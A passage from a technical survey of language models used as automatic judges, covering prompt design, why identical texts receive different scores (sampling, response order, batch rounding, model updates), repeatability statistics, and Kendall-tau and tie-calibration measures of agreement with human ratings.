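| Model | Source only | Reference only | Both |
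|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) | 68.8 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| QwQ (32 billion) | 68.3 | 66.9 | 67.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama (8 billion) | 61.1 | 64.9 | 61.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (7 billion) | 54.9 | 61.1 | 59.3 |

The small models may be too weak to compare texts across languages, so a reference in the target language makes the task easier. The large models do not need one, and a reference may mislead them if it is poor or worded differently from the translation. The human raters in this test did not use references either. The two small models' segment-level results were identical with or without a reference, so the reference helped them only with ranking systems.

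Designers also have to decide how much to ask for in one request. G-Eval sends a separate request for each quality, so scoring a summary takes four requests, for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Popov and colleagues tried a similar split for translation, with one request for errors of meaning and another for all other errors. Joining the two lists found slightly more of the errors that experts had marked but also added many false ones. Merging them with another request removed false errors but also real ones. Both ways of combining the lists did worse overall than a single request.

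The model can score several outputs in one request, much as human raters do in contrastive ESA. Popov and colleagues compared this with separate requests, using two translations of the same source. Scoring both together raised the rate at which Gemini 3 Flash chose the better translation from 68.0 to 73.3 percent, as judged by the errors experts had marked. GPT-5.4 gained about one point and Claude Opus 4.6 did not improve, although all three became better at comparing accuracy and fluency. However, the models missed more errors in each translation. Separate requests are also more practical for tracking one system over time, because its score doesn't depend on which competitor is scored with it.

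Smaller models may do worse when they judge two responses together than when they score each one separately. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o did best on one benchmark when it was given two responses and chose between them (90.5 percent, against 88.0 with separate scores). Llama-3.1-8B reached 79.3 percent with separate scores and no more than 76.8 when given both responses together. Wang and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results, in case a model favored the first or second position. Popov and colleagues found no significant effect of order in their tests.

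### Explanations and reasoning

A model writes its reply in order, so an explanation can affect the score only if it comes first. ChatGPT tended to explain a score after giving it, so the explanation did not affect the score. *Same evaluation, more tokens* (2025) adds a reason for each error in GEMBA-MQM's list, in a format that programs can read easily, so that a human reviewer can check the reasons.

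Asking a model to explain its judgment before scoring can make the scores worse. Wang and colleagues found that requesting a brief explanation first concentrated the probabilities on fewer scores. For GPT-4o, the typical spread fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. The explanation commits the model to one view of the text, so the expected value reflects less of the model's uncertainty. When the models gave scores and the researchers used expected values, leaving out the explanation was better in 30 of 40 cases.

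G-Eval's "chain of thought" is a list of evaluation steps, such as reading the article and identifying its main points, which the model writes from the definition of the quality being scored. These steps become part of the prompt, and the model then replies with only the score. Including the steps raised GPT-4's average correlation with human ratings from 0.500 to 0.514.

Whether reasoning makes a model a better judge evidently depends on the model and the task. *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning and ordinary models with the same GEMBA-MQM prompt. The correlation between the scores from OpenAI's o3-mini and human ratings of English–German segments rose from 0.471 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.577 at the highest. But DeepSeek-R1 reached only 0.364, while DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model it was built on, reached 0.490. For summaries,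 R1 was much better than V3 at judging consistency with the article (0.565 against 0.331) but worse on the other three qualities. *TASER* (2025) reports record results on WMT's 2024 data with reasoning models and suitable prompts.

Zhan and colleagues found that models reasoned too much about easy translations. Rather than relying on prompting alone, they trained models on artificial examples of short, MQM-style evaluations. This cut the amount of reasoning by a factor of about 35 and raised the 7-billion-parameter model's agreement with people by 8.7 points.

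### Instructions, examples and the choice of model

For translation, Popov and colleagues compared these design choices by varying one part of the judge at a time. They used 600 English–Russian translations in which professional linguists had marked errors. Their main measure, F1, combines the share of the errors marked by the linguists that a judge finds with the share of the judge's own marks that match theirs. The linguists scored 45.5 out of 100 when compared with one another. The table shows GPT-5.2's results with three versions of the same instructions, first without examples and then with two annotated translations chosen to cover many kinds of error.

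| Instructions | No examples | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | 34.2 | 45.7 |
| Full definitions | 31.2 | 44.9 |
| Full definitions with short illustrations | 39.3 | 44.8 |

Longer definitions alone made the judge worse, and they were largely unnecessary when the judge had good examples. The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Examples from WMT's ordinary ratings lowered F1 from 39.3 to 37.0, probably because those raters had missed many errors. Examples that several experts had agreed on helped even when they came from a different language pair than the translations being judged.

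The GEMBA-MQM prompt scored only 27.0 at finding errors with its original three examples. With the two new examples it reached 34.7, still far behind the brief instructions. Yet with the new examples it picked the better of two translations 65.3 percent of the time, compared with 64.0 percent for the brief instructions. A prompt that is much better at finding errors may therefore be no better at ranking translations.

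The choice of model had a large effect on both abilities. With the brief instructions and two examples, F1 ranged from 24.6 for DeepSeek-V3.2, which marked far too many errors, to 48.7 for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a slightly lower F1 than GPT-5.4 but was much better at picking the better translation, with 74.7 percent against 67.0. Popov and colleagues also asked GPT-5.4 to review its own list of errors. When it could only add to the list, it marked more real errors but also more false ones, and F1 fell to 47.8. When it could also edit the list, F1 rose slightly, to 49.1.

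Combining different models worked best. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each listed errors, and Claude merged the three lists, which raised F1 to 52.1. But when GPT-5.4 merged the same lists, F1 was 48.0, lower than GPT-5.4 had achieved alone. The full combination costs about $1,720 per 10,000 segments, roughly 20 times as much as one GPT-5.4 request per segment.

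## Why the same text can receive different scores

ChatGPT once gave two identical sentences scores of 90 and 100 in a single reply. *Multidimensional Evaluation for Text Style Transfer Using ChatGPT* (Lai, Toral and Nissim, 2023) tested it as a judge of style transfer, which means rewriting a text in another style while keeping its meaning. Two systems had to make "that way you can still go by your last name!" more formal, and both produced "That way you can still go by your last name." The scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, were for how well each output kept the original meaning.

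The model's explanations don't account for the difference in scores. For the score of 90, it wrote that a comma after "way" would make the sentence more readable, which has nothing to do with meaning. For the score of 100, it described the wording and structure as different from the source, although only a capital letter and the final punctuation mark had changed. The model also wrote each explanation after giving the score, so the explanation could not have influenced it.

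Lai and colleagues put all the versions of a sentence into one request. ChatGPT wrote the scores one after another, and each score depended on all the text before it. When it reached the second of two identical copies, that text contained its scores and explanations for four other versions, including the first copy. So even a model with no randomness, which always gives the same reply to the same request, could score the two copies 90 and 100 every time.

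Variation between calls is a separate problem, in which sending exactly the same request again produces a different score. If each version had gone into its own request, the two copies would have had identical requests, and only variation between calls could have given them different scores. Lai and colleagues suspect that inconsistent scoring is one reason ChatGPT ranked formal versions of the same sentence less accurately than BLEURT did.

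### Random sampling

The most familiar cause of variation between calls is that the software picks tokens at random. A language model first gives every possible next token a raw score, and the temperature determines how the raw scores become probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the raw score of token i, and T is the temperature. Suppose a judge at temperature 1 gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the scores 90, 95 and 80. Two calls then produce the same score 46 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and two calls match 65 percent of the time. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of a 90 approaches 1.

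If the judge writes an explanation or a list of errors first, a random choice early in the reply can change everything after it. In *GEMBA-MQM V2*, Junczys-Dowmunt (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini list the errors in one translation ten times at temperature 0.4, and the resulting penalties ranged from 6 to 55.

### Order and surrounding text

When a judge compares two responses, the verdict can depend on which one comes first. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured this on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons. Swapping the two responses changed 32.0 percent of the verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of the eight judges tested. For four successive models from the Chinese company MiniMax, the figure was between 11.7 and 14.7 percent. Across all eight judges, the more accurate ones were also less affected by order.

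Swapping the order of the responses reveals a judge's systematic bias toward one position, but repeating the request in the same order doesn't. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tried both orders on answers from a stronger and a weaker Gemini model, calling each of two judges ten times per question. The same model won overall in both orders. For Claude Haiku 4.5, identical calls disagreed 2.86 percent of the time in one order and 2.89 percent in the other, so the order didn't cause the variation between calls. Order could matter more when the two responses are closer in quality.

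### Rounding on shared servers

Commercial services often give different replies to the same request even at temperature 0, where there is no random sampling. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) gives an explanation that starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230 after each addition and ends with 1,230. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

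The calculations a language model needs to produce text normally don't depend on which of a graphics processor's (GPU's) many parallel cores finishes first. Engineers at Thinking Machines, an AI company, ran the same large matrix multiplication on a GPU a thousand times and got exactly the same result each time. The company disputes the common explanation that a model's output varies because the cores may finish in a different order each time.

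A language model's score for a text can depend on how many requests the server handles at once. The server groups requests from different users into batches whose size varies with traffic. When a batch is small, the software may split a long sum among several cores so that none sit idle. This changes the order of addition, which can change how the result is rounded. The server would give identical results for an identical batch, but users can't see or control the other requests, so the differences look random to them.

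The rounding differences are tiny and usually have no effect, but they can change the score when two tokens are almost equally likely. If "85" is only slightly more likely than "95", a rounding difference can reverse their order and raise the score by ten points. Batch size hardly affects a COMET score because COMET outputs the calculated number directly instead of choosing between tokens.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU version can all change a model's replies at temperature 0. The problem is worst in reasoning models, where a small rounding difference near the start can lead to different reasoning and a different answer. A judge that reasons before it scores is probably also more affected than one that writes only a number, because its longer reply contains more points where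 the top two tokens are almost equally likely.

### Conflicting reports about temperature zero

Kocmi and Federmann (2023) reported that temperature 0 always returned the same answer, based on rerunning one model. *Same Input, Different Scores* (Lau, 2026) tested five models on answers from a company's chatbot and found that scores could vary even at temperature 0. Each model rated every answer ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at temperature 1, scoring relevance, accuracy and completeness from 0 to 1.

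Completeness scores varied most. Lowering the temperature to 0 made scores from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini clearly more consistent but did little for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Haiku's completeness scores varied slightly more at 0 than at 1. At temperature 1, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the accuracy of a few answers as 1 in some runs and 0 in others. At temperature 0, its scores varied little or not at all, although the paper's abstract describes all five models as inconsistent at that setting.

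The two reports are compatible. Temperature 0 removes random sampling but not rounding differences, and whether those change a score depends on the model, the server and the task. Under GEMBA's prompt, the model gives a number immediately, so a small difference has little chance to grow. Under Lau's prompt, the models had to give reasoning before each of the three scores, so the completeness score, which came last, followed a long stretch of text in which differences could grow. Repeatable scores from one model in 2023 are also weak evidence about five others. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because Lau did not isolate the cause of the variation.

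Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), an early study titled *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, supports the explanation that other users' requests can affect a score by changing the batch. They ran three small open models on their own pair of GPUs, where there were no such requests. With the temperature close to zero, the verdicts were perfectly consistent over 100 repeats.

### Changes to the prompt

Rewording the instructions can change a verdict even when the texts stay the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) wrote two prompts with the same meaning and ran each 20 times per question, using ten questions on both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. In 5 of the 20 question-model pairs, the response that won most often under one prompt did not under the other. Some of these changes could be chance, since close comparisons can go either way in 20 calls. The second prompt also added step-by-step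 instructions, so the prompts differed in more than wording.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* tested seven judges with reworded prompts and found that none was reliable in every setting. Some were sensitive to the exact wording, while others were steady but used the rating scale differently from people. More detailed instructions made the unsteady judges more consistent. This is compatible with the earlier finding by Popov and colleagues that longer definitions made GPT-5.2 worse at finding translation errors, because a judge can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

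The program that reads the reply can also introduce differences. Lau found that models sometimes departed from the required format, so the program recorded wrong or invalid scores. In one of Ayyagari's trials, about 24 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies contained no readable verdict, mostly because the model had started repeating itself and reached the length limit. Having the service enforce a fixed format almost eliminated the problem.

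### Changes to the model

A judge's scores can also change when the provider replaces the model. Junczys-Dowmunt got good results with GPT-4o as a judge of translations in December 2024. When he tried to reproduce them in May 2025 with what appeared to be the same model, the results were so much worse that he considered GPT-4o unsuitable. He recovered the original results only by requesting an older, pinned version, which the provider keeps unchanged under its own name. The paper gives no figures for the change.

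Pinning a model version works only while the provider keeps that version available. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro as judges, but the cloud service withdrew the older one during the study.

Scores can also change when an announced update replaces the judge with a newer version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a set of chatbot answers an average of 8.33 out of 10, while its successor, Sonnet 4.6, gave the same answers an average of 7.64. If someone had scored last year's chatbot with the first judge and this year's with the second, the chatbot would appear to have gotten worse even if its quality had not changed.

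When a new judge scores the same texts differently from the old one, subtracting a constant restores the old scores only if they all moved by the same amount. Suppose the old judge gave three summaries 60, 70 and 80. If the new judge gives them 70, 80 and 90, subtracting 10 restores the old scores. If it gives them 80, 70 and 90, the first two summaries have swapped ranks, and subtracting the same number from every score can't restore their order. If it gives all three 80, the scores no longer distinguish between them.

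When a new judge model replaces an old one, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends a trial run on a fixed set of texts from the relevant subject area. It recommends adjusting the scores if they all shift by the same amount, rescoring the old texts if the order of the trial texts changes, and not using the new judge's scores if it can't tell the trial texts apart. The paper also found that knowing which judge is newer doesn't help predict whether scores will rise or fall.

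### Measuring repeatability

The simplest measure of repeatability is the share of texts that get the same score every time. If a judge scores ten summaries twice and gives eight of them the same score both times, the share is 80 percent.

Researchers often report a flip rate for verdicts on which of two responses is better, but they don't all calculate it the same way. If a judge picks response A in seven of ten calls and B in three, Yagubyan counts the three calls that differ from the majority, which gives 30 percent. Ayyagari counts the pairs of calls that disagree with each other, which gives 21 (7 × 3) of 45 possible pairs, or 47 percent.

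Neither measure takes into account how often scores would match by chance. Krippendorff's alpha does:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers commonly treat 0.8 as the threshold for good agreement.

Suppose a judge scores 100 translations twice. Ninety get 95 both times, and the other ten get 95 once and 80 once. The two scores match for 90 percent of the translations and differ for 10 percent. Because 190 of the 200 scores are 95, two scores drawn at random would differ 9.5 percent of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05), so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.095 = −0.05 despite the 90 percent agreement. No translation got 80 twice, so a low score in one run doesn't help predict which translations will get a low score in the next.

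A second judge also repeats 90 percent of its scores, but it uses 80 and 95 equally often. Chance would then produce 50 percent disagreement, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.50 = 0.80. Prompted judges behave more like the first judge, as GPT-4 did when it gave many scores of 95 with the GEMBA prompt.

Alpha and the intraclass correlation can both be low even for a fairly steady judge if all the texts are about equally good, because small random changes then make up most of the variation in scores. On ordered scales, alpha can count a three-point gap as a larger disagreement than a one-point gap.

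Schroeder and Wood-Doughty used McDonald's omega, which comes from psychological testing. It treats repeated calls like the questions on a questionnaire that are all meant to measure one trait:

ω = (Σλᵢ)² / [(Σλᵢ)² + Σθᵢᵢ + 2Σθᵢⱼ]

Here λᵢ is how strongly call i reflects the judgment common to all calls, θᵢᵢ is the random error in that call, and θᵢⱼ is the error that calls i and j share. Suppose every call has λ = 0.6 and θᵢᵢ = 0.64, and the errors are unrelated, so the last term is zero. Omega is then 1.44/(1.44 + 1.28) = 0.53 for two calls and 36/(36 + 6.4) = 0.85 for ten. It is higher for ten calls because it describes their total, even though the individual calls are no more consistent. Omega therefore can't be compared directly with an alpha.

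### Studies of repeated scoring

Schroeder and Wood-Doughty chose 55 questions and generated five answers to each. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters then picked the best answer 100 times. At temperatures from 0.25 to 1, omega, a measure of consistency, ranged from 0.42 to 0.80, depending on the judge and the type of question. When the judges were given the correct answer and only had to mark answers as right or wrong, omega was about 0.99.

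The lower omega values are hard to interpret. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 reduced Llama-3-8B's omega from 0.712 to 0.661 on one set of questions, even though less random sampling should make verdicts more alike. Omega is designed for numerical scores, and these judges chose among the letters A to E, which have no natural order. The paper's warning about temperature 0 is more convincing. A judge that is 51 percent likely to choose A and 49 percent likely to choose B will choose A every time at temperature 0, so its perfect consistency doesn't show how close the decision was.

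*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three larger open models three times each, with sampling on. The table gives alpha for two of the tasks. In SummaC, the judge labels a summary as consistent or inconsistent with its article. In MT-Bench, it decides which of two chatbots did better in a conversation, or calls a tie.

| Judge | SummaC | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 0.326 | 0.265 |
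| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | 0.628 | 0.507 |
| Qwen3 (32 billion) | 0.788 | 0.563 |

Qwen3 was the steadiest of the three judges, but it gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3 percent of the MT-Bench conversations. On a third task, rating summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 scored coherence and factual consistency fairly steadily, but all three judges scored fluency unreliably.

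Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that switching sampling off makes judges less accurate, but their evidence is weak. Accuracy on SummaC fell by 0.7 points for Llama, 0.5 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.2 for Qwen3. These drops are no larger than the usual variation between runs.

Yagubyan used fewer texts but many more repeats, with 29 tasks and 50 calls for each comparison. At temperature 1, an average of 13.3 percent of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9 percent of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the majority. The rate varied widely between tasks. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict every time on 8 tasks, but more than 20 percent of its verdicts differed from the majority on another 8. At temperature 0, the averages fell to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini.

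Some of this variation is not random, because the order of the two responses changed from call to call. A judge that always chose the first response would have a flip rate of about 50 percent even if its choices involved no randomness. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips at temperature 0 to the provider's servers, but the order of the responses could explain some of them. The paper also reports that GPT-4o-mini favored the first response on 21 of 29 tasks. That could partly be a preference for its own writing, since it had produced one response in every pair.

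The same study had the judges score each response separately, 50 times, on a scale from 1 to 10. The intraclass correlation was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, and a single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points. The responses were all good, with averages of 9.3 and 9.4, which tends to lower the correlation. But developers often have to choose between systems this close, and a one-point difference between two single scores is too small to show which is better.

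Yang and colleagues tested whether a judge repeats its mistakes by sampling several verdicts on each comparison at temperature 0.7 and calculating the correlation between errors. The correlation is 1 if a judge that gets a comparison wrong once gets it wrong every time. On LLMBar, the correlation was between 0.944 and 0.972 for the Qwen3 judges and between 0.664 and 0.706 for MiniMax's. Qwen3-1.7B was therefore highly repeatable, yet it picked the better response only 46.3 percent of the time, less often than chance. MiniMax's judges varied more from call to call but were less affected by the order of the responses.

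### Where the results disagree

Ayyagari reports the largest test of temperature 0. Four judges, each fixed to one version, evaluated the same answers from ten chatbots ten times. For Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, the judge compared each answer with a fixed alternative, and the table shows how often two runs gave different verdicts. For MT-Bench, the judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, and the table shows how often two runs disagreed about which of two chatbots scored higher on a question, or whether they tied.

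| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench, first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – | 14.71% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was almost perfectly consistent in Ayyagari's study, but it was among the least consistent models at temperature 0 in Lau's. The tasks may explain the difference. Lau asked for a fractional score for completeness, which is open to interpretation, while Ayyagari asked for a verdict or a whole number. The cloud service may also have reused some of Haiku's stored replies when a request was repeated, which would make the model look more consistent than it is. Ayyagari could rule out that the service reused replies for every repeated request, but not that it did so for some.

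The instability is concentrated in a minority of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 87.5 percent of the Arena-Hard comparisons. In the rest, two runs disagreed about 40 percent of the time. Most of these are probably close calls, though an ambiguous question could also make the verdict vary.

A low average can also hide how many documents receive contradictory judgments. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar looked for circular rankings of summaries, in which a judge places A above B, B above C, and C above A. On average, only 0.8 to 4.1 percent of the groups of three were circular. But each document has many such groups, and between 33 and 67 percent of documents had at least one circular group.

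### Whether newer judges are steadier

Newer models are not always more consistent than older ones. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's study, Qwen3 was much more consistent than the older Llama 3.1 on SummaC and MT-Bench, but Llama was the most consistent of the study's three models on fluency. GPT-4.1-mini's scores were more reliable than those of the older GPT-4o-mini, but its verdicts at temperature 0 changed more often. Sonnet 4.6 was more consistent than Sonnet 4.5 when comparing answers on Arena-Hard, but less consistent when scoring them on MT-Bench.

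Accuracy is similarly uneven. On LLMBar, the Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters gave correct verdicts 61.7 percent of the time, compared with 46.3 percent for the model with 1.7 billion. In Yang and colleagues' tests, however, no MiniMax release was significantly more accurate than the one before it, and the latest, M2.7, still changed 14.7 percent of its verdicts when the order of the responses was reversed.

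None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may behave differently. The fortyfold gap between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, which come from the same company and generation, suggests that a model's release date is a poor predictor of its repeatability. Anyone who relies on a particular judge can measure its repeatability by having it score a sample of their own texts several times with their own prompt.

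## How agreement with human ratings is measured

Researchers measure a judge's agreement with people at the system, sample or dataset level, and Lai and colleagues give a formula for each in their study of style transfer.

Suppose that systems A, B and C each respond to the same three inputs, and that people and a judge score all nine outputs from 0 to 100.

| Input | Human scores for A, B, C | Judge's scores for A, B, C |
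|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90, 70, 60 | 70, 80, 75 |
| 2 | 60, 80, 50 | 90, 70, 60 |
| 3 | 90, 60, 70 | 80, 75, 60 |
| Average | 80, 70, 60 | 80, 75, 65 |

### Ranking systems

System-level agreement matters to someone choosing which system to release. The usual measure is pairwise accuracy:

accuracy = system pairs that the judge and people put in the same order / all system pairs

*To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021) measures accuracy over pairs of systems. The judge is right about a pair if the difference between the two systems' average scores has the same sign in its ratings as in the human ratings. In the example, the judge's averages and the human averages both rank A above B and B above C, so the judge is right about all three pairs and its accuracy is 3 out of 3.

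Earlier work mostly used Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. According to *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026), researchers moved away from it at the system level because one unusually bad system can distort the result. Suppose people give three good systems averages of 80, 79 and 78, and a judge gives them 70, 71 and 72, reversing their order. If a fourth system gets 20 from people and 10 from the judge, Pearson's correlation over all four is above 0.99. Pairwise accuracy is only 50 percent, because the judge correctly orders only the three of the six pairs that include the bad system.

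### Ranking outputs for one input

Sample-level agreement matters when a program generates several translations of one sentence and has to keep the best. A common measure is Kendall's tau, which researchers calculate for each input and then average. With no tied scores, the formula is

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of output pairs that the judge and people put in the same order (concordant pairs) and D is the number they put in opposite orders (discordant pairs). Tau is 1 if all pairs agree, −1 if all disagree, and about 0 for guessing.

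For input 1, people prefer A to both B and C, and the judge prefers both to A. The judge and people agree only that B is better than C, so τ = (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3. For input 2, they disagree only about A and B, and for input 3 only about B and C, so tau is 1/3 both times. The average is

(−1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3) / 3 = 0.11.

If there are no ties, the share of pairs that a judge orders correctly is (τ + 1)/2, so a τ of 0.11 means that the judge ordered 56 percent of the pairs correctly.

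### Pooling all the outputs

Dataset-level agreement is a single correlation over all outputs, whatever input they came from. It matters when one cutoff has to work for every input, for example when a company sends every translation that scores below 70 to a human editor. Lai and colleagues use Kendall's tau here too, and other studies use Pearson's correlation:

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √[Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²]

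Here hᵢ and mᵢ are the human score and the judge's score for output i, and h̄ and m̄ are their averages over all outputs. In the example, r = 100/√(1,600 × 750) = 0.09. Tau is also close to zero, because of the 36 pairs among the nine outputs, 15 are concordant, 13 are discordant and 8 involve a tie.

A judge can correlate fairly well with human ratings across a dataset just by recognizing which inputs are hard. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, compared ways of measuring agreement on English–German data from WMT 2024. One metric was deliberately limited to the source text, so it gave every translation of a sentence the same score and could not help choose between them. Its pooled Pearson correlation with human ratings was still 0.262, higher than the 0.142 for chrF, which compares each translation with a reference.

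Researchers can also calculate a separate correlation for each system across its inputs and average the results. This shows how well a judge separates a system's good outputs from its bad ones. In *Ties Matter* (2023), Deutsch, Foster and Freitag note that WMT normally grouped translations by input, but pooled them all in 2021 and reported all three groupings in 2022.

### Why the levels give different results

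A judge can rank systems well even if it ranks individual outputs badly, because its errors on different inputs partly cancel in the average. In the example, it scores A 20 points too low on input 1, 30 too high on input 2 and 10 too low on input 3. These errors add up to zero, so A's average is correct. Real test sets have hundreds of inputs, so random errors cancel more fully. If random error typically shifts the difference between two systems by 20 points on one input, it shifts the average difference over 400 inputs by only about 1 point.

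A judge can also order most pairs of outputs correctly and still rank the systems wrongly. Suppose that people score system A 2 points above system B on each of ten inputs. A judge gives the same 2-point difference on nine but puts B 30 points ahead on the tenth, perhaps because it misreads an unusual format. It has ordered 90 percent of the pairs correctly, for an average tau of 0.8, but its average score for B is 1.2 points higher than for A. A small bias toward one system can likewise reverse a close ranking while changing few individual comparisons.

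Dataset-level agreement also depends on how the judge scores outputs for one input relative to those for another. If the judge in the example had scored all three outputs for input 2 lower by 20 points, the pooled Pearson correlation would rise from 0.09 to 0.32, because people gave those outputs their lowest scores. The ranking of systems and the tau for each input would stay the same.

### Tied scores

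Ties are rare at the system level because, as *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) points out, averages over many translations are seldom equal, but they are common among individual outputs. In WMT's 2022 English–German data, 53 percent of the pairs of translations of the same sentence had equal human MQM scores, mostly because neither translation had an error. Prompted models also produce many ties because their scores bunch together. With the GEMBA prompt, GPT-4 gave both translations the same score in 69.6 percent of these pairs, compared with 1.3 percent for COMET-22.

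Versions of Kendall's tau differ mainly in how they treat ties. Besides C and D, the formulas below use H for pairs tied only in the human scores, J for pairs tied only in the judge's, and E for pairs tied in both. The last two columns show an example from *Ties Matter*. People give six translations the scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. Judge P gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, swapping only the last two. Judge Q gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it misses every tie.

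| Measure | Formula | Used at WMT | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ10 | (C − D − J) / (C + D + J) | 2010–2012, 2017–2020 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| τ13 | (C − D) / (C + D) | 2013 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| τ14 | (C − D) / (C + D + J) | 2014–2016 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| τb | (C − D) / √[(C + D + H)(C + D + J)] | 2021–2022 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy with ties | (C + E) / (C + D + H + J + E) | 2023–2025 | 0.93 | 0.60 |

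Judge P gets 14 of the 15 pairs right, and judge Q gets 9 right. Three of the taus still give judge Q a perfect score because they ignore pairs that people scored as equal, and τb gives the two judges nearly the same score. Accuracy with ties, which Deutsch and colleagues proposed, is the only measure in the table that rewards a correctly predicted tie.

τ10 counts each tie in the judge's scores as an error unless people also tied. Breaking all the ties at random therefore improves the result, because about half of the guesses are right. For GPT-3.5 with the GEMBA prompt, this raised τ10 from −0.344 to about 0.15, although the random choices added no information about quality.

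τb has a different problem. If a judge gives every translation of a sentence the same score, τb would require dividing by zero, and in practice researchers leave that sentence out of the average. A judge can therefore improve its result by tying on difficult sentences. In the 2022 English–German data, MaTESe, a trained metric that marks errors and produces many ties, had a higher τb than Google's MetricX (0.281 against 0.270). But its average covered only 773 sentences, compared with 1,133 for MetricX. On the same 773 sentences, MetricX was ahead with 0.296.

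### Tie calibration

Accuracy with ties would put trained metrics such as COMET at a disadvantage because they rarely produce ties. Deutsch and colleagues correct for this with tie calibration, which treats two scores as equal if they differ by no more than a threshold. They try every difference that occurs between the judge's scores as the threshold, keep the one that gives the highest accuracy, and use it for all inputs.

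For example, suppose people score three translations of a sentence 90, 90 and 60, and a metric scores them 84, 82 and 70. The metric correctly ranks the third translation below the other two but misses the tie, so it gets two of the three pairs right and its accuracy is 2/3. With a threshold of 2 points, 84 and 82 count as equal and the accuracy is 3/3. With a threshold of 14, all three scores count as equal and the accuracy falls to 1/3. If this sentence were the whole test set, the program would choose a threshold of 2 points.

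In the 2022 English–German data, the best threshold was 0.11 for COMET-22, 4 points for GPT-4 with the GEMBA prompt and 15 points for GPT-3.5. Scores of 80 and 95 from GPT-3.5 therefore counted as equal. A threshold can also produce inconsistent ties. With a threshold of 1, a score of 2 ties with both 1 and 3, but 1 and 3 do not tie with each other.

The program chooses the threshold using the same human scores it then tests the judge against, so the accuracy is somewhat optimistic. Deutsch and colleagues defend this as a way to treat all judges equally. They also chose thresholds on one year's data and tested them on another's. BLEURT's threshold for English–German worked almost as well in the other year, but its threshold for Chinese–English did not. The human scores were tied for 23 percent of the Chinese–English pairs in 2021 and 41 percent in 2022.

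### When identical outputs get 90 and 100

ChatGPT gave two identical sentences scores of 90 and 100, and such inconsistency can affect these measures. Suppose that A and B produce the same sentence and C a worse one, and that people score them 80, 80 and 60. If the judge gives 90, 100 and 70, it correctly puts C last but wrongly ranks B above A. The accuracy is then 2/3 and τb is 0.82, but τ13 is 1 because it ignores the pair that people scored equally.

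A threshold of 10 points would treat the identical sentences as equal and raise the accuracy to 3/3. But it would also treat every real difference of 10 points or less in the test set as equal. The program would choose that threshold only if it gave the highest accuracy across the whole set.

The inconsistency lowers accuracy more when C's score falls between the other two. If the judge gives A, B and C scores of 90, 100 and 95, it wrongly puts C above A, and the accuracy is 1/3. No threshold raises the accuracy, because any threshold large enough to tie A and B also ties C with both. If the judge had given both copies 100, it would have judged all three pairs correctly.

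The extra 10 points matter less at the system level, where scores are averaged. Lai and colleagues used 40 source sentences for each direction of style transfer, so a 10-point error on one output shifts a system's average by 0.25 points. Repeated errors would cancel out if they favored different systems at random, but not if they always favored the same one.

### Soft pairwise accuracy

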